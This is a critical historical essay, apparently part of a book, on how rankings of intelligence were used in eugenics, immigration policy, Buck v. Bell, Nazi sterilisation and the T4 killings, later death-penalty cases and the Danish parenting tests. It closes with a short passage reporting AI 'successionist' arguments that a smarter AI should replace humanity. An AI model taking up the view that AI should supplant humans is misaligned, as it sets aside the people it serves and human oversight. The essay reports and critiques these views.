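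Goddard also thought "feeble-mindedness" was inherited like the colour of a pea. In *The Kallikak Family* (1912) he claimed that a soldier of the American Revolution, whom he called Martin Kallikak, had fathered a son by a "feeble-minded" girl from a tavern before marrying a respectable Quaker. Goddard counted 480 descendants of the son and classed 143 of them as "feeble-minded", but he found hardly any problems among nearly 500 descendants of the marriage. Kite, who did much of the fieldwork, diagnosed living people after a short visit and dead ones from what their neighbours remembered. The two sides of the family had also grown up in very different homes, so the comparison, like Galton's family trees, couldn't separate heredity from upbringing. Genealogists later found that the son wasn't the soldier's child.

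Terman extended the test to adults and published his revision, the Stanford-Binet, in 1916. He gave every range of scores a label. Above 140 was "near" genius or genius, 90 to 110 was average, 80 to 90 was dullness, and below 70 was definite "feeble-mindedness". He predicted that testing would eventually reduce the number of children born to the "feeble-minded", and with it crime and poverty. After describing two boys with IQs in the high seventies, he wrote that such dullness was very common among Mexican, Native American and Black families and seemed to be racial, though he hadn't tested a representative sample of any of these groups. He wanted these children in separate classes, and regretted that society could not yet be persuaded to stop them from having children when they grew up.

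Binet had not used a child's score to predict the child's future, but Goddard and Terman treated the same kind of score as a forecast about both the child and the child's future descendants.

### Goddard's figures from Ellis Island

American law had barred "feeble-minded persons" from immigrating since 1907, so a low score on an intelligence test could help to get someone sent back. In 1913 Goddard sent two assistants to Ellis Island, the immigration station in New York harbour, for about two and a half months. They used interpreters to test passengers from steerage, the cheapest class. Goddard published the results in 1917.

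| Group | Number tested | Share scoring as "feeble-minded" |
|---|---|---|
| Russians | 45 | 87% |
| Jews | 35 | 83% |
| Hungarians | 22 | 80% |
| Italians | 50 | 79% |

These percentages describe a selected group, not immigrants in general. Government doctors had already removed passengers whom they recognised as disabled, and Goddard's assistants then passed over those who were obviously normal. For example, if 1,000 people landed, 700 of them were obviously normal and 240 of the other 300 failed the test, the assistants would report a failure rate of 80 per cent, though only 24 per cent of the 1,000 had failed. Goddard warned in the article that he wasn't estimating the rate among immigrants, or even among these four groups, but people who quoted his figures often left out the warning.

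The test would have been flawed even with a fairer sample, because some of the passengers had never held a pencil and all of them had just crossed an ocean. On an earlier visit by Goddard, an interpreter watched a young man fail and said that he himself couldn't have answered those questions when he first came to America. Goddard reported that he had convinced the interpreter the young man was defective.

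Goddard was less certain about the cause. He thought the immigrants' low scores probably owed more to deprivation than to heredity, in which case their children might turn out well. He also suggested the country might have a use for "morons" in work nobody else wanted to do. By 1928 he had changed his mind about much of this and admitted that he had joined his opponents. He said most "morons" could learn to manage their own lives and didn't need to live in institutions.

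### The Army tests

After the United States entered the First World War in April 1917, Robert Yerkes, the president of the American Psychological Association, persuaded the army to let psychologists test its recruits. He, Terman, Goddard and a few others wrote the tests at Vineland within weeks. By early 1919 examiners had tested about 1.75 million men.

Men who could read English took a written test called Army Alpha. In one question, they had to say whether Crisco was a patent medicine, a disinfectant, a toothpaste or a food product, and in another, what had made Christy Mathewson famous. (Crisco is a cooking fat, and Mathewson pitched for the New York Giants.) Men who couldn't read English, or who failed Alpha, were meant to take Army Beta, in which examiners mimed the instructions and the men completed pictures by adding missing parts, such as the net on a tennis court or the horn on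 a phonograph.

A farmer who had recently arrived from Sicily might reason well and still not know what a phonograph looked like. Binet would have had the examiner check for such gaps first, but examiners couldn't do that with a hall full of men taking a timed test. Many recruits scored zero on whole sections, which suggests they hadn't understood what to do.

Yerkes edited the official report, which was published in 1921. It put the average mental age of white recruits at about 13, compared with about 11 for men born in Russia, Italy and Poland, and 10.4 for Black recruits. Terman had put the average adult's mental age at 16. If a "moron" was anyone with a mental age below 13, nearly half of the white recruits were "morons", though most of them had been earning a living before the army called them up.

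### Lippmann's average mile

Popular writers began telling Americans that the average adult had the mind of a child of thirteen or fourteen. The journalist Walter Lippmann replied in six articles in the *New Republic* in the autumn of 1922. He argued that the average adult can't have less than average adult intelligence, and that claiming otherwise was as silly as saying the average mile is three-quarters of a mile long. Terman had based his adult mental age of 16 on a small group that included businessmen and high-school students. When a much larger sample gave a lower average, the sensible conclusion was that Terman had set the standard too high.

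Lippmann thought the tests might help schools sort pupils into classes, as long as people judged them by how well they did this. He denied that psychologists had measured intelligence, which they hadn't managed to define, or shown that it was fixed by heredity. He also pointed out that the testers chose the questions and the time limits, and so largely decided how many people would get high marks. His greatest fear was that teachers would take a low score as a final judgement on a child and stop trying.

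Terman's reply was mostly sarcastic. He likened Lippmann to people who thought the earth was flat. To ridicule the idea that a child's early years affect test scores, he called for research into different makes of pacifiers and safety pins. He could reasonably have argued that the tests predicted schoolwork fairly well. But Lippmann had allowed for that, and a test can predict how a child will do at school without showing why. Lippmann answered that he hated "the impudence" of claiming to judge a person's predestined fitness for life in fifty minutes.

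### Brigham's ranking and his retraction

Carl Brigham, a psychologist at Princeton, used the Army results to rank races in *A Study of American Intelligence* (1923), for which Yerkes wrote a foreword. He borrowed the lawyer Madison Grant's division of Europeans into Nordic, Alpine and Mediterranean races. The Army had recorded men's birthplaces but not which of Grant's races they belonged to, so Brigham estimated how much "blood" of each race every country had. He ranked Nordics first, then Alpines, then Mediterraneans, with Black Americans last. He wanted less immigration from southern and eastern Europe.

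Immigrants who had lived in the United States for more than twenty years scored about as well as men born there, while those who had arrived within the previous five years scored more than two years lower in mental age. An obvious explanation was that men did better as they became more familiar with English and with American things such as tennis and Crisco. Brigham argued instead that each wave of immigrants had been worse than the last because fewer of them were Nordic. Either explanation would account for the higher scores of earlier arrivals. To choose between them, Brigham would have had to retest the same immigrants after some years in the country, and he had no such figures.

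Black recruits from several northern states also scored higher on average than white recruits from several southern ones, which schooling explains much more easily than race. Brigham suggested that the most intelligent Black people had moved north. In the 1930s the psychologist Otto Klineberg tested this idea in New York. Black children who had come from the South scored higher the longer they had lived in the city, and school records didn't show that the children who left the South had been unusually good pupils.

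Brigham withdrew his conclusions in 1930, six years after Congress had passed the immigration law he wanted. He called his own study one of the most pretentious of the racial comparisons and wrote that it was "without foundation". He explained that the parts of the Army tests measured different things, so he should not have added them into one score, and that a test in English couldn't fairly compare people who had grown up speaking other languages.

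### Did the tests shape the Immigration Act of 1924?

A 1921 law limited yearly immigration from each European country to 3 per cent of the number of people born there who were living in the United States at the 1910 census. The Immigration Act of 1924 cut this to 2 per cent and used the 1890 census, taken before most Italians, Poles and Russian Jews had arrived. Italy's quota fell from about 42,000 people a year to fewer than 4,000. The Act also shut out almost all immigrants from Asia.

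Stephen Jay Gould argued in *The Mismeasure of Man* that the Army test results profoundly affected this debate, and that members of Congress continually cited them. He thought the consequences were terrible because the immigration quotas later kept out many Jews trying to escape the Nazis.

The psychologists Mark Snyderman and Richard Herrnstein reviewed the record in 1983 and found very little to support Gould's claim. The Act doesn't mention intelligence tests. They came up only once in more than 600 pages of floor debate, when a speaker criticised them and nobody defended them. They were discussed briefly in committee hearings, but the committees didn't ask Goddard, Terman or Yerkes to testify.

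Snyderman and Herrnstein have the better evidence on what Congress said about the tests. The timing also supports them: Congress had imposed a literacy test in 1917 and the first quotas in 1921, two years before Brigham's book, and trade unions had long complained that immigrants lowered wages. But the congressional record can't show what congressmen read at home, and newspapers and magazines had given the Army figures plenty of attention.

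Although Congress made little use of the tests, it may still have relied on the ranking, since supporters of the Act could believe that southern Europeans were inferior without evidence from IQ tests. The chairman of the House immigration committee, Albert Johnson, was an active eugenicist and an ally of Grant's. His committee had appointed Harry Laughlin, of the Eugenics Record Office in New York, as its expert eugenics agent. Laughlin testified about how many foreign-born people lived in prisons and asylums, and concluded that recent immigrants were of poorer stock.

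### The trial of Carrie Buck

IQ tests played a much clearer part in a sterilisation case. In 1924 Virginia passed a law that allowed state institutions to sterilise inmates they believed had hereditary "feeble-mindedness" or certain other conditions. Albert Priddy, who ran the Virginia Colony for Epileptics and Feeble-Minded near Lynchburg, wanted a court to approve the law before he relied on it, and he chose Carrie Buck, who was eighteen, for the test case.

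Buck had lived since early childhood with a foster family in Charlottesville, the Dobbses. At seventeen she became pregnant, and the Dobbses had her committed to the Colony, where her mother Emma already lived. Buck's daughter Vivian was born in March 1924, and the Dobbses took the baby.

At the trial that November, the state had three kinds of evidence.

1. On the Stanford-Binet test, Carrie had a mental age of nine, and Emma a mental age of just under eight.
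2. Teachers and neighbours described various relatives as peculiar. Several of these witnesses didn't know Carrie. Laughlin, who had never met the family either, wrote in a deposition that they belonged to the "shiftless, ignorant, and worthless class" of white Southerners.
3. A social worker, Caroline Wilhelm, had seen Vivian at about seven months old and thought the baby had a look that was "not quite normal", though she couldn't say what it was. She admitted that knowing about the mother might have prejudiced her.

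The state needed Vivian as evidence because low scores from two people don't establish much about heredity, particularly when one had brought up the other for only a few years. Adding a third generation made the family appear to show a pattern. Yet no test could predict how intelligent a seven-month-old baby would be.

Buck's lawyer, Irving Whitehead, called no witnesses. He was an old friend of the state's lawyer and had sat on the Colony's board, where he had supported sterilisation. Priddy died soon after the trial, and the case became known as Buck v. Bell, after his successor, John Bell.

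### "Three generations of imbeciles"

The United States Supreme Court decided *Buck v. Bell* on 2 May 1927, by eight votes to one. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote the opinion, which is less than three pages long. Pierce Butler dissented without giving reasons.

Holmes accepted the facts as the Virginia courts had found them, and noted that the law gave Buck notice, a hearing and the right to appeal. The state had said that sterilisation would also be good for Buck, because it could then release her. Holmes argued that the country may call on its best citizens to give their lives in war, so it can surely ask a smaller sacrifice of those "who already sap the strength of the State". He thought it better to prevent the "manifestly unfit" from having children than to wait and execute those children for crimes or let them starve. He also reasoned that if a state could make people accept vaccination,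 it could have a woman's Fallopian tubes cut. He concluded, "Three generations of imbeciles are enough." Whitehead objected that the law treated people in institutions differently from equally disabled people outside them, but Holmes dismissed this as the usual last resort of constitutional arguments.

Holmes's comparison of sterilisation with vaccination is poor. He cited a 1905 case in which Massachusetts had fined a man five dollars for refusing a smallpox vaccine, but had not vaccinated him by force. A vaccine also protects the person who receives it, and smallpox spreads to neighbours within days, whereas Holmes could only guess whether Buck would have more children and whether they would do any harm.

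The comparison with soldiers fails for a different reason. A country at war drafts people because it needs them to fight, and it still owes them something as citizens. Virginia chose Buck for sterilisation because its officials thought the world would be better without people like her. In the terms used at the start of this history, the state was claiming a right to replace her family line as well as to rule her. Its evidence was two test scores and one person's impression of her baby.

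Holmes was even careless about the ranking. By Goddard's definitions, a mental age of nine made Carrie Buck a "moron" and not an "imbecile".

### What researchers found about the Bucks

Bell sterilised Carrie Buck in October 1927 and the Colony soon released her. She married twice, did domestic work and looked after elderly people. Reporters and scholars who met her in old age found that she read the newspaper every day and did the crossword. She died in 1983.

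The legal historian Paul Lombardo found much of what the trial had left out. Carrie's school records show that she had moved up normally each year until the Dobbses took her out of school to do housework, and her last teacher had rated her lessons and behaviour "very good". Carrie said the Dobbses' nephew had raped her, which gave the family a reason to send her away. Vivian went to school in Charlottesville and made the honour roll in 1931. She died the following year, aged eight, of an intestinal illness after measles.

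Carrie's younger sister Doris was sterilised at the Colony too. The staff told her she was having her appendix out. She and her husband tried for years to have children, and she didn't learn the truth until around 1980.

These discoveries refute the placement claim on which the case depended. But like Banneker's almanac, they would not help someone who lacked the ability, such as a woman who really did have a mental age of nine.

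More than thirty American states passed sterilisation laws at one time or another, and they sterilised more than 60,000 people under them. California sterilised about 20,000 and Virginia about 8,000. German officials studied the American laws before writing their own in 1933. In *Skinner v. Oklahoma* (1942), the Supreme Court struck down a law that allowed Oklahoma to sterilise some repeat offenders, but it has never formally overruled *Buck v. Bell*. Virginia repealed its law in 1974.

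### IQ as a protection from execution

American courts now use low IQ scores to limit what a state may do to someone. In *Atkins v. Virginia* (2002), the Supreme Court ruled that executing people with an intellectual disability violates the Eighth Amendment's ban on cruel and unusual punishment. The Court accepted that such people may know right from wrong, but it was not persuaded that executing them would do much to deter others or to give them the punishment they deserved. It left the states to decide how to identify who has such a disability.

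This is another threshold, and much depends on where it lies. About two people in a hundred score 70 or below, but almost five in a hundred score 75 or below. In *Hall v. Florida* (2014), the defendant had seven valid scores between 71 and 80, and Florida refused to consider any other evidence of disability because none was 70 or lower. The Court wrote that intellectual disability "is a condition, not a number," and ruled that Florida had to allow for the tests' margin of error and let him present evidence about his daily life.

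In *Hamm v. Smith* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court had a chance to say how courts should treat multiple IQ scores. Joseph Smith murdered Durk Van Dam in Alabama in 1997, and a judge sentenced him to death. To establish intellectual disability in Alabama, a prisoner must prove that he has an IQ of 70 or below and serious difficulties with everyday skills, and that both began before he was eighteen. The opinions give Smith's five scores as 75, 74, 72, 78 and 74. Allowing for measurement error, the 72 could mean an IQ as low as 69. A federal judge called it a close case, also considered Smith's school records and his family's testimony, and found that he was intellectually disabled.

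On 21 May 2026 the Supreme Court dismissed Alabama's appeal without deciding how to combine scores. Brett Kavanaugh, Amy Coney Barrett and the three liberal justices voted to dismiss it, and the other four justices dissented, according to PBS's *Supreme Court dismisses Alabama's bid to execute inmate with borderline intellectual disability*. The lower court's ruling therefore stands, and Alabama can't execute Smith.

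Justice Clarence Thomas complained in dissent that the lower courts had spared Smith on the bare possibility that all five scores were too high. The scores themselves support Thomas, with a median of 74 and an average of 74.6. The opinions give margins of error for three of the tests, and these overlap only between 72 and 75. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, who agreed with the dismissal, cites a professional association's argument that when someone's scores are all far below 100, his true score is probably lower still. Usually the opposite is true, and people with very low scores tend to do a little better next time. The argument can be right about a combined score, because doing badly on five tests is rarer than doing badly on one. But if the tests correlate at about 0.8, which is plausible, combining Smith's scores this way gives roughly 72.

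Smith's case therefore depends on the other evidence, where Sotomayor's argument is stronger. None of the experts, including Alabama's, had combined the scores with a formula. They all used their judgement to weigh the scores alongside other information about him. Professional bodies recommend this, and *Hall* allows it. The evidence about his abilities was mixed, and Thomas stresses that Smith reads at the level of a sixteen- or seventeen-year-old.

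Thomas would go further and overrule *Atkins*. He thinks the Eighth Amendment originally banned cruel methods of punishment and had nothing to do with the intelligence of the person punished. If he is right, better intelligence tests would not change whether the amendment allows an execution.

### Denmark and the Greenlandic families

Danish local authorities considering taking a child into care can have psychologists assess the parents in a "parental competence examination", which may include standardised tests. According to the National Catholic Register's *Why Did Denmark Make Mothers Pass a Parenting Test*, these tests involve maths problems and geography questions.

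Greenland was a Danish colony and is still part of the Danish kingdom. In May 2022 Aaja Chemnitz Larsen, who represents it in the Danish parliament, asked whether the authorities should review cases in which they had removed Greenlandic children, since critics said the test gave a misleading picture of the parents' intelligence. The Danish Ministry of Social Affairs (2022) published her question with the minister's answer. In January 2025 the Danish and Greenlandic governments agreed to stop using standardised psychological tests in these cases. Euronews (2025) reported that about 460 children with a Greenlandic background were then living away from home.

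The change became law on 1 May 2025 through *Lov om ændring af barnets lov*, an act of the Danish parliament (Folketinget). Where a local authority would have used such a test on someone with close ties to Greenland, it must now ask a special unit with knowledge of Greenlandic language and culture to make the assessment. It must also ask the unit to review existing placements that involved a test. Parents normally have to consent, but the authority can go ahead without their consent for the child's sake.

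According to a parliamentary document from Folketinget, the reason is that nobody had adapted the tests to Greenlandic language and culture, so the results might misrepresent how well parents could look after a child. The same objection was made to the Army tests. The law does not address a second objection, that a mother can do badly on geography questions and still know what to do when her baby has a fever. This is as true in Copenhagen as in Nuuk, but Danish authorities may still use the tests on other families.

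The law also did not immediately stop the removals. In August 2025 officials took eighteen-year-old Ivana Brønlund's baby an hour after she gave birth. She won her appeal the following month, and The Irish Times' *Woman forced to give up baby an hour after birth wins* (2025) quotes a campaigner saying that many other cases had the same flaws.

Danish authorities took Keira Kronvold's daughter Zammi from her two hours after the birth in November 2024, before the law changed. Kronvold says someone told her that the test would show whether she was "civilised enough". On 8 May 2026 a Danish high court ruled that the removal was unlawful, as Miranda Bryant reported in *Greenlandic woman wins case against Danish authorities who removed her two-hour-old child*. Dnevnik.hr's Croatian report, *Zbog sramotnog testa za podobnost roditelja oduzeli su joj bebu*, adds that the court found the tests outdated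 and the removal a breach of an international convention on indigenous peoples. The court didn't order Zammi's return because the authorities had since assessed Kronvold again under the new rules. Zammi was by then eighteen months old and living with a Danish foster family. Earlier that week a lower court had rejected Kronvold's request to have her back.

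## Sterilisation and killing in Germany, 1920 to 1945

In 1920, seven years before the US Supreme Court allowed Virginia to sterilise Carrie Buck, two German professors argued that the law should permit the killing of some people with severe mental disabilities. Karl Binding, a retired professor of criminal law who died that year, wrote the legal half of *Permitting the Destruction of Life Unworthy of Living* (Binding and Hoche, 1920). Alfred Hoche, a psychiatrist at Freiburg, wrote the medical half. According to T4-Denkmal's *The debate about the »annihilation of life unworthy of life«*, a philosophy student called Adolf Jost had already demanded a legal "right to die" in 1895, partly out of compassion for very ill people and partly because their lives seemed to be of little benefit.

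### Binding and Hoche on "mental death"

Binding thought some human lives had permanently lost all value, both to the people living them and to society. He named three groups: incurable patients who begged for death, "incurable idiots", and unconscious people who would wake only to misery. But in the German original, *Die Freigabe der Vernichtung lebensunwerten Lebens*, he insisted on full respect for the will to live of even the sickest and most useless person, and ruled out killing a mentally weak person who was happy to be alive. Relatives or guardians would have to apply to a committee of two doctors and a lawyer, who would have to agree unanimously. A mother who looked after her child herself could refuse.

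Binding's second group doesn't meet his own condition that a permitted killing must be a deliverance for the person who dies, because he also says that these people don't find their lives unbearable. He points out that they have no will to live for a killer to overcome, but lacking that will is not the same as needing release. Most of the suffering he describes is their families', and he also regrets the working lives that nurses spend on them. He is relaxed about mistakes, arguing that humanity loses so many members through error that one more or less hardly counts.

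Hoche called these people's condition "mental death" and included in it some people with dementia and schizophrenia as well as people disabled from birth. He claimed that their brains could not produce clear ideas, feelings or acts of will, that they could not form a picture of the world, that they had no emotional ties to anyone and, most importantly, that they lacked self-consciousness. He placed them on an intellectual level otherwise found only "deep down in the animal series". He argued that killing them violated no claim, because they could not inwardly claim a right to live.

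This view uses self-consciousness as its threshold, and it has the weakness Bentham pointed out in his footnote on animals. Hoche says that pity for the "mentally dead" is a mistake because they don't suffer. But he grants that they have the elementary feelings of animal life, and pain is one of the most elementary feelings. His rejection of pity also undercuts his co-author, who had presented the killings as acts of pity.

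Hoche had also asked German asylums for their accounts, and found that caring for an "idiot" cost an average of 1,300 marks a year. He estimated that 20,000 to 30,000 such people were living in institutions, at a total cost of 26 to 39 million marks a year. He called them "ballast existences". He compared Germany, which had just lost a war, to a difficult expedition with no room for people of half, quarter or one-eighth strength. He cited the American polar explorer Adolphus Greely, who had a companion shot for eating more than his ration, and a member of Captain Scott's polar party who walked out into the snow to save the others. But asylum patients had neither broken a rule that kept everyone alive, as the first man had, nor chosen to die, as the second did.

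The argument from cost does not depend on the argument from self-consciousness. The expedition in Hoche's analogy also had no room for a man who could do only a quarter of a day's work, though such a man is fully self-conscious. Hoche promised that Germany would keep caring for such people, but he also complained about the effort it spent on "weaklings of all sorts".

Many doctors, lawyers and clergymen rejected the book. Ewald Meltzer, who ran an asylum for children in Saxony, opposed it and asked the parents of his patients whether they would agree to a painless end to their child's life. To his surprise, 119 of the 162 who replied said they would. Brody and Cooper, in *Binding and Hoche's "Life Unworthy of Life"*, find that parts of the argument foreshadow Nazi thinking and others contradict what the Nazis did. Binding's rule about the will to live is the clearest contradiction, since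 many patients the Nazis later killed knew what was coming and begged or fought to stay alive.

### The law of July 1933 and its American model

In 1932 Prussian health officials drafted a law for voluntary sterilisation. The Nazis took power the following January and made sterilisation compulsory. The *Law for the Prevention of Offspring with Hereditary Diseases* (14 July 1933), published in English by German History in Documents and Images, allowed a public health doctor or the head of an institution to apply to have someone sterilised. A "hereditary health court" of one judge and two doctors decided each case, and the police could use force.

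According to *Kallmann Syndrome*, an article about a German psychiatrist of the period, the Prussian draft drew on the work of Harry Laughlin, the American eugenicist who had testified against Carrie Buck's family. Laughlin had published a model sterilisation law in 1922, and the German act lists many of the same conditions.

| Laughlin's model law, 1922 | German law, 1933 |
|---|---|
| "Feeble-minded" | Congenital mental deficiency |
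| Insane | Schizophrenia; manic depression |
| Epileptic | Hereditary epilepsy |
| Inebriate | Chronic alcoholism |
| Blind | Hereditary blindness |
| Deaf | Hereditary deafness |
| Deformed | Serious hereditary deformity |
| Criminal | not included |
| Diseased (such as tuberculosis and syphilis) | not included |
| Dependent (such as orphans and paupers) | not included |
| not listed separately | Huntington's disease |

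The German consul general in New York supplied the text of the act for *Eugenical Sterilization in Germany* (Eugenical News, 1933). The article's commentary noted with some pride that the act resembled the American model. In 1936 Heidelberg University gave Laughlin an honorary doctorate. Germans had campaigned for "racial hygiene" since the 1890s and would hardly have needed Laughlin to give them the idea, but they gained a draft to work from and a respectable precedent in American practice.

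The German law was written more narrowly than Laughlin's, but the courts applied it far more widely than any American state had applied its own. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum estimates that doctors forcibly sterilised 400,000 people under it in twelve years, more than six times the American total over seventy years. Several thousand people, most of them women, died from the operation.

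"Congenital feeble-mindedness" was the most common ground for sterilisation. In one count from the law's first years, it was the basis for 9,169 orders for women and 7,901 for men, more than half of the total. Schizophrenia accounted for a quarter and epilepsy for 14 per cent.

### A questionnaire on Luther, Bismarck and boiling water

Regulations issued in December 1933 included a standard intelligence questionnaire. A doctor might ask what the capital of France was, who Luther and Bismarck were, or why houses are taller in towns than in the country. The person had to explain the difference between a mistake and a lie, and why nobody may set fire even to his own house. Another task, much like one of Binet's, was to make a sentence from "soldier", "war" and "fatherland".

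Binet had arranged his tests by the age at which normal children pass them. The German form had no such standard, so each doctor decided how many wrong answers made a person "feeble-minded", and the doctor was often the official who had applied for the sterilisation. Many questions tested schooling, and many of the people who had to answer them had left school early or attended a special school. *Zwangssterilisation an (ehemaligen) Hilfsschülerinnen und Hilfsschülern im Nationalsozialismus* (Hofmann-Mildebrath, 2004), a study of about 2,000 files from Krefeld, in the Rhineland, describes these special schools as a collecting basin for the sterilisation programme. It shows that teachers' reports on children carried great weight in later proceedings.

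Some courts treated the questionnaire as decisive. In an order that USHMM has translated, the judges found that an intelligence test "completely confirms the presence of feeblemindedness" in a man called August Alzen.

### "Proving oneself in life"

The questionnaire soon produced results that officials didn't want. Doctors who tried it on healthy country people found that many also did badly, and some of the people who failed were loyal Party members. Gerhard Wagner, leader of the Nazi doctors' organisation, complained that the courts relied too much on school knowledge. Other people answered well but lived in ways that officials disliked.

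Officials and judges dealt with both problems by giving more weight to *Lebensbewährung*, or "proving oneself in life". Hofmann-Mildebrath explains that the courts used this to mean living largely independently at work and at home. A hard-working farmhand who couldn't name the capital of France might now escape sterilisation. But the official commentary on the law allowed courts to find "feeble-mindedness" in a person's judgement and morals as well as in their test answers, so a quick-witted man who kept losing jobs, or a woman with several illegitimate children, might still be sterilised. USHMM notes that doctors sterilised many people, including Black and Romani Germans, as "feebleminded" after police officers or social workers had labelled them "asocial".

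It can be reasonable to look at how somebody lives, and the US Supreme Court required Florida to do much the same in *Hall*. But if German officials had wanted a better measure of intelligence, they would have needed a way to check the new standard against the old one, and to accept the result when it went against them. Instead, they could rely on whichever standard produced the answer they expected. They started with a fairly clear idea of whom they considered inferior, and changed the measure until its results matched.

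The new standard offered little protection against a determined health officer, as the case of Else V. in Krefeld shows. Born in 1919, she was the youngest of eight children and the only one to attend a special school. After her mother went blind, she ran the household, did the shopping and looked after the animals. The health officer, Franz Klaholt, reported her in August 1939. The court found no congenital "feeble-mindedness" and closed the case, but Klaholt had it reopened. Her father pointed out that his wife held the Mother's Cross, a medal the state awarded only to mothers of "hereditarily healthy" children, and in September 1940 the court again found in Else's favour. Klaholt appealed. The higher court sent her to an asylum for three weeks, its director wrote a 26-page report against her, and surgeons sterilised her in September 1941.

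### Why some Nazi psychologists distrusted intelligence tests

Psychologists who supported the regime had a different complaint. Erich Jaensch, a professor at Marburg, divided people into psychological types and described a "countertype", rootless and over-intellectual, which he associated with Jews and big cities. In *Grundsätze für Auslese, Intelligenzprüfung usw*, Jaensch (1938) attacked what he saw as a sinking culture of "dead things" and pure ideas remote from reality. The people he wanted Germany to be rid of would have scored well on a test that rewarded quick abstract reasoning. In a companion article, *Die Intelligenzprüfung unter völkischem und typologischem Gesichtspunkt*, Becker (1938) drew on 312 people examined in Marburg and Wetzlar. They were sorted by type mainly with tests of perception, such as after-images and a rotating spiral.

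JTA's *Munich Book Daring Nazi Wrath Sees Jews Brighter Than Germans* quotes Fritz Lenz, a leading racial hygienist, as writing that "the average Jew possesses a higher intelligence than the average German", an open admission of what made such tests awkward. Lenz meant this partly as a warning not to underestimate an adversary. If he had believed that the more intelligent race should rule, he would have had to support Jewish rule in Germany. He supported the Nazis instead, so his racial doctrine can't have rested on the ranking of intelligence.

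### T4 and the value of a patient's work

In October 1939 Hitler signed a note authorising doctors to grant a "mercy death" to incurable patients. He backdated it to 1 September, the day Germany invaded Poland. The killing programme later took the name T4 from its Berlin address, Tiergartenstrasse 4.

The Interior Ministry sent registration forms to asylums, which had to report several groups of patients:

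- people with conditions such as schizophrenia, epilepsy, senile illness or "feeble-mindedness" who could do no work in the institution, or only mechanical work
- people who had been there for at least five years
- the criminally insane
- people who were not German citizens or not of "German or related blood"

The form had a space for the kind of work a patient did and how well they did it. Many asylum directors didn't know its purpose. Some suspected that the government wanted workers for the war, so they understated what their best patients could do to keep them. Three doctors in turn judged copies of each form, usually without seeing the patient, and marked a red plus for death or a blue minus for life.

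About 30,000 patients' files survive. Gerrit Hohendorf, Maike Rotzoll and their colleagues sampled some 3,000 of them and compared the victims with patients who had lived. The most important difference was the quality of the patients' work. A man with a serious diagnosis who was useful in the laundry had a better chance of survival than a man with a milder diagnosis who was not useful.

The regime had prepared the public for this way of thinking. On a 1936 propaganda slide, reproduced in USHMM's *German Law Authorizes Sterilization for Prevention of Hereditary Diseases*, it claimed that a healthy family could live for a day on the 5.50 Reichsmarks spent on one person with a hereditary illness. Schoolchildren worked out how many houses the state could build for the price of an asylum. T4's statisticians later calculated that its killings would save about 885 million Reichsmarks over ten years.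 That is about 1,260 Reichsmarks a year for each person killed, close to the figure Hoche had used in 1920, though in a different currency.

By late August 1941, the T4 programme had gassed 70,273 people in six killing centres. Hitler then stopped the gassing of asylum patients, but *Can Psychiatry be Misused Again?* describes how hospital staff went on killing patients by injection and starvation until 1945. A separate programme killed at least 5,000 disabled children. Historians put the total death toll at roughly 200,000 in Germany and Austria, or 250,000 to 300,000 including occupied Europe.

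### Galen's sermon

On 3 August 1941 Clemens August von Galen, the Catholic bishop of Münster, described the killings from the pulpit and called them murder. He had known about them for a year. He said that officials condemned these patients as unproductive, as people scrap an old machine or slaughter a cow that has stopped giving milk. If the state may kill some unproductive people, he argued, it may in principle kill all of them, and a committee would only have to put them on its list. He named invalids who had worn out their health at work, soldiers who came home crippled, and everyone in his congregation who expected to grow old.

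T4's doctors looked at how well patients worked, so self-consciousness alone would not protect a wounded soldier, though a defender of Hoche could fairly say that it would under Hoche's own argument. Productivity also differs from most of the measures in this history because nobody keeps a high rank for life. Every worker in Münster would one day be too old to work, whereas Galton never had to fear falling into one of his own lower grades. The killing did spread from 1941, when T4 doctors began visiting concentration camps to select prisoners to be killed, many of them too sick to work. Hospitals later killed forced labourers with tuberculosis.

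Galen's warning appealed to listeners' concern for their own future, so it didn't cover people whose conditions they would never share, such as those born with severe disabilities. But he also said that God forbids killing innocent people, and that a sick person keeps the right to live whether or not anyone finds them useful.

The sermon circulated in secret copies, and the gassings stopped three weeks later. Historians disagree about how much Galen influenced that decision. Public unease was already growing, and T4 had reached its original target of about 70,000 deaths. The regime left Galen alone because it feared unrest among Catholics, but it executed three Lübeck priests who had passed his sermons on.

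### Intelligence, race, money and war

The ranking of minds explains much of the sterilisation programme. More than half of the cases were based on alleged "feeble-mindedness", and many began with a questionnaire or a school report. But the law also covered deafness, blindness and deformed limbs. Elisabeth R., one of Hofmann-Mildebrath's witnesses, was sixteen when surgeons sterilised her after an inquiry into her family's club feet.

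It explains less of T4. Hoche's idea of "mental death" helped doctors think of patients as already gone, but the forms gave more weight to patients' ability to work, and more of those killed had been diagnosed with schizophrenia than with "feeble-mindedness". The war also mattered. Hitler reportedly said in 1935 that he would wait for a war to deal with incurable patients, because people would object less. In the autumn of 1939 SS units shot thousands of Polish and German patients, partly to free the buildings for soldiers and German settlers.

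Racial doctrine was separate from both. In 1937 doctors secretly and illegally sterilised several hundred children because of their race. Their mothers were German and their fathers were African soldiers from the French occupation. T4 exempted many patients who could work, but from 1940 it collected Jewish patients and killed them as a group, whatever their diagnosis or ability to work. Galen's warning about judging people by productivity couldn't have helped them, but his argument from God's commandment applied equally to them. About a hundred T4 staff later ran the camps at Belzec, Sobibor and Treblinka, where the SS murdered some 1.7 million Jews regardless of their abilities.

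## The argument that a more intelligent AI should succeed humanity

Most people who have argued that one group should serve another, or make way for it, belonged to the group they ranked higher. AI successionists expect AI to rank above humans and want humans to make way for it, even if humanity dies out. Galton came close to this position when he ranked the ancient Athenians above the English, but the Athenians no longer existed, so the English could not make way for them.

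### From *Mind Children* to the Worthy Successor

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, made an early version of this argument in *Mind Children* (1988). He estimated that a computer would need about ten trillion calculations a second to match a human brain, and expected robots with human intelligence to be common within fifty years. He predicted that people would live off the robots' work for a time, but that the robots would later leave to seek their own fortunes, "while we, their aged parents, silently fade away". Moravec thought little would have to be lost, because the machines could remember almost everything about us.

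Richard Sutton argued for the same outcome in a 2023 talk called "AI Succession". He said people should embrace succession and prepare for it, and asked why anyone would want "greater beings kept subservient".

The physicist Guillaume Verdon, who posts as Beff Jezos, helped found effective accelerationism, or e/acc, in 2022. He believes that the universe tends towards ever more intelligent systems and that people should help this along by building AI as fast as they can. Sigal Samuel's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (Vox, 2026) quotes him as writing that e/acc "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". The investor Marc Andreessen has named e/acc thinkers among his "patron saints", and Garry Tan, who runs the start-up funder Y Combinator, put "e/acc" in his social media biography. This doesn't prove that either man would accept human extinction, since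 a person can like e/acc mainly because it opposes regulation.

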